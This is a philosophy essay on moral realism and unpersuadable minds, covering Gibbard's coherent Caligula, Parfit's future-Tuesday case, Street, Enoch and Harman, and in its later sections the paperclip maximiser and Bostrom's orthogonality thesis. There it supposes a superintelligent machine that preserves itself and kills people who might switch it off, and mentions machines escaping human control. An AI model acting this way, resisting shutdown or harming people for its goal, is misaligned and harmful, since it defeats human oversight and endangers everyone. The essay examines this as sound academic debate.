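We can't use the tests to find out which group is right, because we have to know that before we can apply them. A realist may say there is no conflict, because the same basic principle requires different acts in a hive, where idle brothers might cause everyone else to starve. If so, the case doesn't show that evolution could have given us the opposite basic principles.

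Other moral beliefs look less safe than the belief about brothers. Street also imagines humans who had evolved more like bonobos and felt that all kinds of circumstances called for sex with all kinds of partners. Bonobos are among our closest living relatives, so a smaller change than in the hive-bee case might have given us different views about sex. Culture can change people's views much faster than evolution can. Actual moral disagreement is some evidence that we could easily have believed otherwise about many questions.

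### Whether a safe belief can still be a coincidence

Suppose you learn that a drug in your coffee is the only reason you believe a certain hundred-digit number is prime. The drug can't produce any other belief, and you were almost certain to drink it. If the number is prime, it is necessarily prime, so your belief is sensitive and safe. Yet you should surely stop trusting it until you have checked the number. One explanation is that the number's being prime had nothing to do with why you believed it was.

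Defenders of Modal Security could reply that the discovery does give you reason to doubt that your belief is safe, since for all you know the number isn't prime. But a debunker could say the same about learning that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs. The two sides would then return to arguing about whether we may rely on those beliefs while examining them.

Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, argue that a reliable match between beliefs and facts isn't enough. They criticise realists who try to defend our moral beliefs without claiming that moral facts explain those beliefs or the reverse. Their argument is a problem for both Enoch's third factor and the appeal to safety. Naturalists can try to supply a causal explanation, but non-naturalists who think moral facts cause nothing have to find another kind of explanation or deny that they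 need one.

*Completing the Coincidence Argument Against Metaethical Nonnaturalism* (2025), an Ohio State University thesis, treats disagreement about the coincidence argument as disagreement about its reliability condition. It evaluates the existing versions of this condition and proposes another, but concludes that none of them is perfect. If so, debunkers don't yet have a fully satisfactory account of what our moral beliefs are supposed to lack. The drug example still suggests that a safe belief can lack something important.

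In his book *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson defends the view that we know many mind-independent normative truths. He also replies to Street's criticism of the Cornell realists, a group of naturalists that includes Sturgeon. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that even if Williamson is right, knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. On this view, a hive woman could learn that killing her brother is wrong and still wonder whether to kill him. A realist may reply that she has already answered her question, because wondering what to do is the same as wondering what one ought to do.

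## The coherent Caligula: agents who reason well and value cruelty

The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a dissenter who reasons without error. His ideally coherent Caligula wants only to make other people suffer, and he pursues this aim as intelligently as anyone could. The historical emperor was murdered by officers of his own guard after ruling for less than four years, but Gibbard's Caligula would keep his guards content. He would also look after his health, keep his promises when doing so served his aim, and learn a great deal of medicine. He would know exactly how much his victims suffered, because he could hardly pursue his aim without that knowledge.

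Suppose Caligula also denies that torturing people for fun is wrong. (An agent might instead admit this and not care, as the paperclip maximiser does.) To change his mind, we would have to start from something he accepts, such as a wish to be fair, and show him that torture conflicts with it. But his only basic aim is other people's suffering, and torture serves that aim. So step 2, the claim that there is a possible mind no argument could persuade, seems to hold for coherent agents as well as for broken ones.

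Korsgaard would deny that this Caligula is fully coherent. She thinks that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, and so to moral duties. Her argument, in outline, is that Caligula treats his aims as worth pursuing because he has chosen them, so he must value the capacity to choose. Other people have the same capacity, so he must value it in them too. The usual reply is that the last step doesn't follow. A football supporter can want his team to win because it is his team, and want the other side to lose, without contradicting himself. Caligula can likewise value his own capacity to choose because it is his. Unless Korsgaard can justify the last step, a coherent Caligula remains possible.

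### Pain on Tuesdays

Caligula is so repellent that it is hard to judge his reasoning separately from his character. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a structurally similar case without victims. A man cares equally about the pleasures and pains in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain he is in as much as anyone would. He has no strange belief about Tuesdays that explains this indifference; it is just one of his preferences.

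Suppose that on Sunday a surgeon offers him an operation that will cause one unit of pain on Monday or 100 units on Tuesday. He books it for Tuesday. The surgeon charges £10 to change an appointment.

| Day | His options | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1 unit on Monday, or 100 on Tuesday | Books Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 100 units now, or 1 next Monday | Pays £10 to move the operation to Monday |
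| Wednesday | 1 unit on Monday, or 100 the day after | Pays £10 to move it back to Tuesday |

He can go on like this every week. After a year he will have spent about £1,000 and still not had the operation.

He could save the money by making the first booking irrevocable, but then he would be working against himself, paying the surgeon on Sunday to ignore his phone calls and trying to escape on Tuesday. Street, whose Darwinian dilemma for realism came up in the last section, draws attention to this conflict. According to Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body each Tuesday. That makes it hard to tell whether the man is being irrational or wronging somebody else, since the Sunday man arranges agony for a Tuesday man who objects to it.

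The reversal also creates a difficulty for the view that reasons depend on attitudes, because the man's attitudes change from day to day. On Sunday he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, but he knows that he will. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, asks what this view should say about reasons that depend on what we will care about later.

### Indy

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes an imaginary man, Indy, whose preference never reverses. Some bizarre evolutionary history might have given him a mind that changes in a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. He chooses 100 units of pain on Tuesday over one on Monday, lies calmly through the operation and has no regrets on Wednesday, so the surgeon would never collect a fee from him.

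An onlooker could point out that Indy has had 99 more units of pain than he needed, but Indy can work that out too. He disagrees only about whether the pain he feels on Tuesdays matters, and it has never mattered to him, on Tuesdays or any other day. Street thinks that once we picture him in this much detail, he no longer seems irrational. She concludes that he is making no mistake, and that what matters to a person depends on that person's attitudes. She calls agents like Indy ideally coherent eccentrics, and Caligula is another.

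Chappell replies that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays. In a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he had stopped minding his pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His detachment comes before any belief about the date and changes what the pain is like, so he may be responding to that difference rather than to the day. Anybody might sensibly schedule an operation for a day when it won't bother them.

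To remove this complication, Chappell imagines a man who experiences pain in the same way all week and discounts Tuesday's pain because it is Tuesday's. The man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine that can reproduce the whole experience of suffering. If necessary, the machine will convince him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering, and Chappell thinks he then no longer looks reasonable. Choosing the moderate suffering would show that he cares about Tuesdays after all.

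This is a good objection to Street's use of Indy, because it shows that Indy seems sane largely because he doesn't really suffer. But Chappell hasn't found any inconsistency in the man who chooses the intense suffering. That man will be desperate for it to stop, but only because the machine has deceived him about the date, and he knew this would happen when he chose. Chappell says the choice is intuitively irrational. Most people will agree, but someone who thinks only inconsistency is irrational has to treat this intuition as a mistake.

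Parfit objected that the preference draws an arbitrary line. He compared it with the attitude of a man who cares about other people only if they are within a mile of him. Neither man has to be incoherent, because each believes the date or the distance makes all the difference and applies his rule without exception. Accusing them of treating like cases differently assumes that these differences don't matter, which is already a claim about what matters.

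Caligula's defenders can't use Street's defense of Indy. We came to tolerate Indy's choice by learning that his Tuesday pain was less awful than we had supposed, but however vividly we imagine Caligula, his victims still suffer in the ordinary way.

### How attitudes could make reasons

Street defends Humean constructivism, the view that a person has a reason to act if the judgment that she does survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Berker, in *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), explains the reasoning behind it using Street's example of a trip to Rome. Someone judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and that flying is the only way. Street thinks this person can't also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason to get on a plane. If she seems to, she doesn't really think she must get to Rome. This is supposed to be a fact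 about what it is to value something, which even a realist could accept.

If Caligula judges that he has conclusive reason to hurt a prisoner, and heating an iron is the only way to do it, then by his own standards he has a reason to heat the iron. Street adds that he really does have that reason. Berker objects that this further claim can't follow merely from what valuing involves. Suppose Caligula also judges that his guard has conclusive reason to hurt the prisoner. By Caligula's standards, the guard then has a reason to heat the iron, but nobody would infer that the guard really has one. Anyone who says that people's own judgments give them reasons, while other people's judgments about them don't, is taking a position on where reasons come from.

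Berker makes a similar point about conflicting judgments. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chilli and to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street resolves the conflict in favour of the judgment that is more deeply Beth's, as measured by how strongly Beth holds it and how central it is to her outlook. That is a sensible answer, but Berker thinks it also relies on an intuition about what people have reason to do.

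This makes it harder for Street to object that realists bring in a claim about reasons while she uses only logic and psychology, but it doesn't refute her view.

Her view also has the unwelcome consequence that Caligula has no reason to stop, and has reason to heat the iron. A constructivist can add that the rest of us have excellent reasons to overthrow him, because we care about his victims. We can also call him cruel and lock him up without waiting for him to agree. But on her view, when the prisoner begs him to think of the pain he is causing, that pain gives him no reason to stop.

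Street apparently softens this by separating moral reasons from what a person has most reason to do overall. According to a reader's comment on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), she warns that our intuitions about the word "moral" may not be a guide to reasons in general. Perhaps Caligula acts immorally while doing what he has most reason to do.

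The same reader saw a difficulty in this. Caligula, or a species of aliens that hunted humans for sport, would plausibly not be morally good, regardless of anyone's attitudes. So a constructivist who separates morality from reasons may end up with moral truths that don't depend on attitudes and give some agents no reason to act. The reader wasn't sure this was a problem, but it would be an odd result for an argument against moral realism, since moral claims could then be objectively true, and arbitrary only in that some agents have no reason to obey them. It would also bring back the question of how we came to know these truths, which constructivism was supposed to avoid.

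Exapologist prefers a version of constructivism in which the shared basic values of a species, which natural selection produced, give all its members reasons. A human Caligula might then have a reason to stop, because most humans value one another's welfare. But a defender of this view would have to explain why other humans' values give him reasons if he doesn't share them. And an alien Caligula whose whole species enjoyed cruelty would still have no reason to stop.

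### What coherence leaves out

Realists usually reply that there is more to rationality than coherence. A man who thinks he has reason to count the blades of grass on his lawn all day may be perfectly consistent, but he is wrong about what is worth doing. Caligula is likewise coherent but not substantively rational, because he doesn't respond to the reasons against torture.

Parfit (2001) says that facts give us reasons when they count in favour of our believing, wanting or doing something. If you are about to jump into a canal and haven't noticed that it is frozen, you have a reason not to jump, even though it can't motivate you. Street can explain this reason by your own attitudes, since you would presumably rather not break your legs. But Caligula knows all about his prisoner's pain and wants more of it, and a realist has to say that the pain counts against heating the iron even for him.

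Anti-realists complain that calling Caligula substantively irrational only relabels the disagreement. If they ask what he is missing, the realist answers that he is missing a reason. If they ask what a reason is, Parfit says that it counts in favour of an act or attitude, and admits that "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for". He thinks the concept is too basic to explain in a more helpful way. The label therefore adds nothing to the claim that Caligula ought to stop, and won't move anyone who doubts that claim.

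But "rational means coherent" is also a label, and neither label can settle whether a prisoner's agony gives her torturer a reason to stop.

The Tuesday case helps the realist here. Many people with no view about moral realism find it hard to believe that 100 units of real agony give a man no reason to choose one unit instead, just because he would feel them on a Tuesday. Anyone who agrees has accepted at least one reason that doesn't depend on the agent's attitudes. This doesn't commit them to moral reasons, because an egoist could accept that his own pain always gives him a reason, even on Tuesdays, while denying that anyone else's does. But he couldn't defend his view by saying that all reasons come from attitudes.

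### Whether ideal agents would agree

Michael Smith hoped to keep reasons objective without giving up their connection to desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he proposed that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that form a coherent and unified whole. Smith thought that such agents would converge, wanting the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever desires they started with.

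Smith is unusual among realists because his view makes a version of step 3 true. If even one fully rational agent wanted torture to continue, then on Smith's definition no one would have an objective reason to stop it. He therefore has to deny that the coherent Caligula would still value cruelty if he were fully rational.

He found some encouragement in history, since people who once argued about slavery now largely agree. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that convergence doesn't support realism if a theory about people's ways of life explains their agreements as well as their disagreements. The agreement is also among humans, who start out with much in common, so it reveals little about an agent with no sympathy whose desires are already perfectly unified. Making Caligula's desires more coherent won't make him care about his victims, because he has only one basic desire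 and it conflicts with nothing.

Many anti-realists also use ideal agents. They say that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value, which allows people to be wrong about their own values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares much of this outlook but doubts that idealisation settles as much as its supporters hope. You could idealise someone by giving them more information, more time, or thousands of copies of themselves to argue with. These procedures may lead to different conclusions, and the facts don't seem to determine which procedure has authority. If you use your present attitudes to choose one, you give your views about procedures priority over all your other views, and it isn't obvious why they should have it.

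Carlsmith also doubts that he should always defer to the result. He imagines a vastly enhanced version of himself whose favourite world his present self can't understand. If he had to create either that world or one full of happy puppies, he thinks the puppies would be a fairly safe bet. He holds that each of us has to decide how far to trust such a being.

Whether an idealised Caligula would still value cruelty could depend on the procedure used to idealise him. He might lose his taste for torture if he spent a year living through the experiences of each of his victims, but become better at it if he spent that time studying anatomy. We would call the first procedure an education, while he would probably call it brainwashing and refuse. To say that only one of these procedures produces the ideal Caligula, we would need a standard for improving a person's values, and he may not accept ours.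 Carlsmith regards the extent to which idealised agents would agree as an empirical question, but he guesses that they would disagree a good deal and that their conclusions would depend heavily on where they began.

### Tolhurst's twin

Caligula could also be the dissenter in Tolhurst's argument that no moral belief is justified. In steps, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument runs roughly like this:

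1. If your belief is justified, there could not be a person who is like you in every epistemically relevant respect (every respect that bears on whether a belief is justified) and believes the opposite.
2. Someone who shares your non-moral beliefs and reasons as well as you do is like you in every respect that is relevant to a moral belief.
3. For any moral belief you hold, there could be someone who shares your non-moral beliefs, reasons as well as you do, and believes the opposite.
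4. So none of your moral beliefs is justified.

We can imagine a Caligula who shares all your beliefs about history, medicine and the nervous system, and scores the same as you on every test of logic, but still believes that there is nothing wrong with torture for fun. Unlike the mind with the trapdoor, he would notice a bad argument as quickly as you would.

Tolhurst thought the best way out was to reject step 2 by supposing that people have a special ability to detect moral truth, which you might have and your twin might lack. Two people can have the same education and skill in logic while only one can tell red from green, and we don't conclude that her beliefs about colour are unjustified. But a colour-blind man can check that she has an ability he lacks. He can number some apples on the underside, shuffle them, and find that she sorts them the same way every time and that her sorting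 matches instrument readings. Caligula could confirm that you sort acts consistently into right and wrong, but he would have no independent instrument for checking whether you were detecting anything beyond the suffering, which he detects at least as well as you do.

Tolhurst accepted that a realist who posits this ability takes on "a significant theoretical debt", and left open whether she could meet it. He thought we should judge this by whether realism with the special ability explains our moral and non-moral experience, as a whole, better than its rivals do. Enoch reports the worry that appealing to a faculty of rational intuition merely names the mystery. But perhaps the ability is just ordinary sympathy combined with good judgment, and Caligula lacks the sympathy. That would explain the difference between you and him without any new faculty, but the realist would still have to show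 that sympathy leads people towards the truth.

Permissivists, who think that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, will reject step 1 instead. Two detectives may study the same file, reason equally well and suspect different people. Perhaps both are justified, although at most one is right. If the same holds in ethics, your belief about torture can be justified even though your twin disagrees.

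This reply may concede more than the realist wants, because it suggests that Caligula's belief could be justified too. Permissivism, the view that rational people can sometimes disagree on the same evidence, is also easiest to accept when the evidence is mixed, as in the detectives' file. Few people think the case for and against torturing someone for fun is finely balanced. To use permissivism to defend our belief that such torture is wrong, we would have to say that the same evidence can justify complete confidence in opposite answers. Many permissivists may not want to go that far.

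Tolhurst meant his argument to apply only to moral beliefs as realists understand them, but the encyclopedia also notes that none of the argument's premises mentions realism and that he doesn't explain how adopting another theory would help. A relativist might say that if your belief is about your own standards and your twin's is about his, the two beliefs don't contradict each other, so his is no threat to yours. But the relativist then has to explain why the two of you seem to disagree.

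It is also unclear why the twin has to share only your *non-moral* beliefs. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch considers the view that a disagreement is faultless if it would survive the removal of every false non-moral belief, and he asks why false moral beliefs shouldn't count as faults too. If there are moral truths, a person who believes moral falsehoods is mistaken. A scientific disagreement might also survive the removal of every mistake outside science, and nobody thinks this would refute scientific realism. The same objection applies to Tolhurst's step 2, which treats your twin's moral outlook as irrelevant to how well placed he is to judge a moral question.

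### Joan and John do a sum

Enoch's main target is a shorter argument from possible disagreement. Its premise is that two people could disagree about a moral question without either being irrational, and its conclusion is that there is no objective fact about that question. As he notes, this argument requires no evidence that such people exist. But it does require a claim about what it is rationally permissible to believe, and it threatens realism in general only if such disagreement is possible on many important moral questions. Caligula is a good candidate for one party to the disagreement because he would disagree with us about nearly all of those questions.

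It is hard to say what counts as irrational. Enoch observes that if only inconsistency counts, crazy views about physics can be faultless too. If every mistake counts, the inference to "no objective fact" looks much better, since two people who contradict each other without either making a mistake can't be disagreeing about an objective fact. But then anyone who calls Caligula faultless has assumed that he is not mistaken about torture, which the argument was supposed to show. Enoch looks for a standard in between, and suggests that neither party should have a "cognitive shortcoming". The standard examples are errors of logic, in a fairly broad sense, and missing evidence.

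He doubts that the inference works even on this reading. He admits that a realist would be in trouble if her only reply were that unjustified beliefs may still be true, but he questions whether our moral beliefs would lose their justification. A determined sceptic about the external world may have no cognitive shortcoming, and we may be unable to convince him that there are tables, but it doesn't follow that we aren't justified in believing in them.

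Enoch then asks why we should believe faultless moral disagreement is possible. The usual reason is that we know careful, intelligent people who have heard all the arguments and still disagree. He compares them with Joan and John, who separately work through a long calculation and get different answers. Both are sober, careful and good at calculating, and neither lacks any information. You would conclude that at least one of them had slipped, even if you couldn't find the slip and had no other evidence of one, rather than that a sum can have two right answers or none. Similarly, if one person sees a shape as square and another sees it as oblong, you assume that one of them has poor eyesight or is standing in the wrong place.

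Suppose Dana thinks the state should criminalise certain drugs and Dan thinks it shouldn't, and neither seems to be reasoning badly. A realist can treat this disagreement as she treats the sum, and infer that at least one of them has made a mistake. Someone who already rejects realism won't draw that inference. So Enoch thinks the argument begs the question, because its premise is persuasive only to people who have already rejected realism or at least haven't accepted it.

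Unlike with Dan and Dana, we don't have to infer from Caligula's behaviour that he reasons well, because Gibbard stipulates it. We therefore know that the disagreement comes from his values and not from a mistake somebody might find later, which may help the anti-realist. But Enoch's reply covers this case too. Some difference in psychology, and perhaps in the brain, must also explain why Joan and John got different answers. Whether we call such a difference a defect depends mainly on whether we think there was a fact for one of them to miss. Gibbard can stipulate that Caligula is consistent and knows all the non-moral facts, but if he also stipulates that Caligula has missed nothing, he assumes that there is no moral truth to miss.

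By the same reasoning, a realist can't use Caligula's cruelty to show that he has missed something. The case is more useful to someone who is undecided. Enoch concedes that if she finds it implausible to attribute a cognitive shortcoming to either side, the disagreement has some weight against realism. Many people would say that Caligula's problem is wickedness rather than ignorance. Enoch also concedes that realists need some account of why intelligent and sensitive people go wrong in ethics, but he thinks they can reply to the argument before they have one.

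The anti-realist faces a further problem because philosophers disagree about this argument too. Some of them are coherent, well informed and still unconvinced after decades. If a persistent disagreement with no apparent shortcoming on either side shows that there is no fact of the matter, then there is no fact about whether Caligula's coherence counts against realism. Enoch asks whether it is plausible that a person could reject gender equality without any cognitive shortcoming, but couldn't reject the anti-realist's favourite argument without one. An anti-realist might answer that philosophical disputes differ from moral ones in some relevant way, but she would then have to explain the difference without assuming that philosophy has facts to discover and ethics doesn't.

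## The paperclip maximiser: knowing what is right without being moved by it

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine that is better than any human at physics, engineering and long-range planning, and whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The machine also pursues steel, electricity and its own survival, but only because they lead to more paperclips. Unlike Caligula, it has no interest in anyone's pain, but it would kill everybody on Earth if it could use the atoms in their bodies or if they were likely to switch it off.

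Suppose we ask the machine whether it is wrong to kill people for paperclips. A disbelieving machine answers no, and no argument will change its mind. An indifferent machine answers yes. It can tell murder from self-defence, and it might even point out moral mistakes we have missed. It kills us anyway, because it cares only about making paperclips.

Only the disbelieving machine is a mind that no argument could persuade. The indifferent machine has accepted our argument, so it doesn't support step 2. It also agrees with our moral claims, so it can hardly show that they are untrue or unjustified. But many people who cite unpersuadable minds seem to be thinking of the indifferent machine. The reader of Yudkowsky's who compared morality with the age of the Earth wondered whether people who said they were bothered by the lack of universally compelling arguments were really bothered by the idea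 that a very intelligent agent could have any goal at all.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends this idea under the name "the orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, there is a possible agent at nearly every point. Bostrom's other examples are a machine that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that only wants to calculate more decimal places of pi. He thinks either would be easier to build than a machine with human values.

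The thesis says "almost" because a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. It is also only a thesis about what is possible, which is all that step 2 requires. Jessica Taylor points out that an agent might exist in the mathematical sense for every combination of intelligence and goal, while some combinations are far more likely than others.

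Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could have plenty of this skill, whether or not his preference is irrational. Defining intelligence this way makes the thesis much easier to accept, since being good at finding means doesn't seem to commit an agent to any particular end. It also lets a realist say that the paperclip maximiser is brilliant but not substantively rational.

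David Hume held that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, and that action also requires a desire. If he was right, the machine could learn every moral truth and keep making paperclips. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view, however. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, the machine might have a desire for paperclips strong enough to outweigh them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a superb planner might lack some faculty that this understanding requires.

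A forum post, *the domain of orthogonality*, objects that few dangerous machines could lack such a faculty. A machine that wants to turn the world into paperclips must predict how people will try to stop it, which requires learning the morals that guide them. If those morals are objective truths that move whoever learns them, they will move the machine too. The post concedes that a machine might be powerful enough not to need to predict us, and that merely implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate it.

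A simpler reply is that the machine can learn what people think is wrong without coming to think that it is wrong. Similarly, an atheist who studies a religious community may predict exactly which foods its members will refuse, without believing that any god forbids them.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

The following claims are all attractive, but they conflict:

1. There are moral facts, and they forbid killing people to make paperclips.
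2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn these facts.
3. Learning them necessarily motivates an agent to act on them.
4. An agent of any intelligence can have any final goal.

If claims 1 to 3 are true, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would learn that it mustn't kill people for paperclips, and would be motivated not to. So it couldn't have paperclips as its only final goal, and claim 4 would be false. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls claims 1 to 3 together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute every part of it.

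The strength of the motivation matters. If learning the moral facts gave the machine only a slight concern for human life, alongside its enormous concern for paperclips, it would no longer have a single final goal, but we would be no safer. Claim 3 excludes every murderous machine only if it means that moral knowledge outweighs all other motives. That is hard to believe of human beings, who often do things they know to be wrong.

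| Claim given up | Who gives it up | What they can say about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral facts that forbid the killing | Error theorists | There is no moral truth for it to learn |
| The same claim, if the facts have to be independent of attitudes | Many constructivists and relativists | The moral truths that apply to it may depend on attitudes or standards it doesn't share with us |
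| Any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them | Realists who think moral knowledge takes more than intelligence | It may master physics and never grasp that killing is wrong |
| Learning them necessarily motivates | Realists who separate moral knowledge from motivation | It may know that killing is wrong and not care |
| An agent of any intelligence can have any final goal | Kantians who think that reason itself imposes moral aims | If it were intelligent enough, it would not pursue paperclips alone |

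Two of these positions let a realist accept that paperclip maximisers are possible. Such machines are a problem for realism only if moral facts would have to be facts that every intelligent agent could learn and would then act on. J. L. Mackie held a similar view. He argued that an objective value would have to move anyone who knew about it, and that the world contains nothing so strange. A realist can agree that no such values exist but deny that moral facts would have to move everyone who knew about them.

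### Two kinds of internalism

The claim that moral knowledge necessarily motivates is a form of internalism, a name philosophers give to several views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation*, Stephen Darwall coined the names of two of them, judgment internalism and existence internalism, in 1983. Judgment internalism, also called motivational internalism, holds that if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, then necessarily I will be motivated to do it, as Bromwich (2013) states it. Existence internalism, in the version that matters here, holds that someone morally ought to do something only if they are motivated to do it, or would be under suitable conditions.

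If judgment internalism is true, a machine that isn't even slightly inclined against killing doesn't sincerely judge that it ought not to kill, whatever it tells us. It knows only which acts humans call wrong. So a judgment internalist thinks we have misdescribed the indifferent machine, though a machine that behaves exactly the same way could still exist. This need not worry a realist, because killing can be wrong whether or not the machine judges that it is.

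Externalists, who reject judgment internalism, think minds rather like the indifferent machine already exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist, an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but remains utterly indifferent to them. Bromwich reports that externalists also point to psychopaths and people with depression. A depressed woman may be certain that she ought to visit her father in hospital but have no inclination to go.

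Some internalists reply that moral judgments necessarily motivate people only when they are rational or psychologically normal. That may well be right about the depressed woman, who would probably want to go if she were well. But a thesis about normal human psychology doesn't exclude the machine, and a thesis about rational agents excludes it only if indifference to morality is irrational. (Whether the machine means what we mean by "wrong" is a further question, which the two communities in the next case raise more directly.)

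Existence internalism is a much greater threat to realism. It implies that if nothing could move the machine to spare us, it is not true that the machine ought to spare us.

*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* distinguishes judgment internalism from several other views that people confuse with it. One is moral rationalism, the view that if you morally ought to do something, you have a reason to do it. Another is internalism about reasons, the view that you have a reason to do something only if you want to do it, or would under idealised circumstances. Together they lead to the same conclusion as existence internalism:

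1. If the machine morally ought to spare us, it has a reason to spare us.
2. If it has a reason to spare us, it would want to spare us under idealised circumstances.
3. It would not want to spare us under any such circumstances.
4. So it is not true that the machine morally ought to spare us.

A realist who grants the third line must reject one of the first two. Parfit would reject the second, because he thinks the fact that we would die gives even the machine a reason against its plan. Other philosophers reject the first line and hold that the machine would act wrongly even though it has no reason to act otherwise. They accept step 3 if "arbitrary" means "gives some agents no reason to act", but deny that this makes any moral claim false. The drawback of their view is that it gives morality less authority than many people thought it had.

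### Harman's argument from motivation

Gilbert Harman, who argued that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral judgments, also used existence internalism to argue for relativism. Enoch sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Someone morally ought to do something only if they are motivated to do it, or would be under suitable conditions.
2. Agents' motivations differ so much that there is no type of action that all of them are, or would be, motivated to perform.
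3. So no judgment about what someone morally ought to do is true of everyone.

The result is relativism about whom a moral claim applies to. It doesn't imply that the truth of a sentence about the machine can depend on who says it.

Enoch thinks a realist can't answer Harman just by finding a motive that all human beings share, such as some concern for others, because Harman's argument works just as well with merely possible agents. The paperclip maximiser is one such agent. Even if every human felt sympathy for others, that would not show that a machine without sympathy ought to spare us.

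Harman gave the similar example of visitors from outer space who don't care at all about human life. He thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, although we would resist them. It does sound odd, but perhaps only because there would be no point in telling them. There is also no point in shouting to a deaf man that his house is on fire, but that doesn't make it false. A defender of Harman could reply that "ought", unlike "on fire", is meant to guide the person it is about. But we also use "ought" about people we cannot guide, including the dead.

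Enoch accepts that the argument is valid but rejects its first premise. He thinks the premise implies something even more clearly false, namely Harman's view that we can't truly say Hitler ought to have acted differently. He also suspects that nobody can give an acceptable account of the "suitable conditions". If they include caring about other people, for instance, the premise no longer exempts anybody from morality, but if they include only full information and clear thinking, it exempts Hitler so long as he would still have been unmoved.

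But Enoch doesn't think he has to refute the premise. He argues that nobody has a reason to accept it unless they are already highly suspicious of realism, so using it against a realist begs the question. The anti-realist needs an independent argument for existence internalism, and pointing out that agents have different motives doesn't provide one. In Enoch's view, the internalist premise is enough to defeat realism by itself, so "the realist game is already over" by the time Harman mentions differences in motivation.

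Harman needs both premises to reach his conclusion, because existence internalism would be compatible with obligations that apply to everyone if the same considerations would move every possible agent. Enoch's point still holds against robust realism if existence internalism makes obligations depend on what agents would want.

### Motives that every agent must have

Some philosophers try to answer Harman by arguing that nobody could be an agent without certain motives, so morality would reach every possible agent. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, calls this approach constitutivism. Its best-known defenders are Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman.

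Constitutivists think that nobody can act without a certain aim, just as nobody can play chess without aiming for checkmate. Someone who moves the pieces correctly without that aim isn't really playing, so a player can't sensibly ask why checkmate should matter in the game. For Korsgaard, an agent has to constitute itself, or unify itself into a single author of what it does. Velleman has suggested that agents aim to make sense of what they are doing.

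Enoch objects that we can still ask why we should play. There could be a game just like chess but without the aim of checkmate, and the rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to prefer chess. He imagines a "shmagent", which lacks the aims that make something an agent but otherwise resembles one as closely as possible. If Korsgaard told the paperclip maximiser that it couldn't count as an agent without valuing humanity, it could reply that it was happy to be a shmagent and keep making paperclips. To answer the machine, a constitutivist seems to need a reason to be an agent that doesn't itself come from agency.

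One constitutivist reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable, since anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority.

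Even if one of these replies succeeds, it may not help us with the machine. The machine makes plans and carries them out, so it is an agent in the ordinary sense. If agents aim to make sense of what they are doing, the machine does so very well, since everything it does has the same simple explanation. It is also more unified than most people. So any aim that would rule out killing us seems to be one that a planner could lack.

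Korsgaard tried to bridge this gap by arguing that anyone who values their own capacity to choose must value everyone's. The machine resists this argument even better than Caligula does, because it may value its capacity to choose only as a means to making paperclips. It would then give up that capacity if a simpler mechanism could make more of them.

Enoch adds that constitutivism would not help a robust realist like him even if it succeeded. It would show that obligations apply to every agent, but they would depend on the motives every agent must have. A robust realist thinks that killing us would be wrong even if being an agent required no particular motive.

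### Whether the machine would revise its goal

The same dispute has arisen about artificial intelligence, where the practical question is whether a very capable machine might discover that its goal was wrong and abandon it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who worry about paperclip maximisers use "intelligence" in two senses. They grant that instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals, can serve any goal. But they think a machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the wide range of abilities humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that it matters more that they both enjoy the game than that the adult wins.

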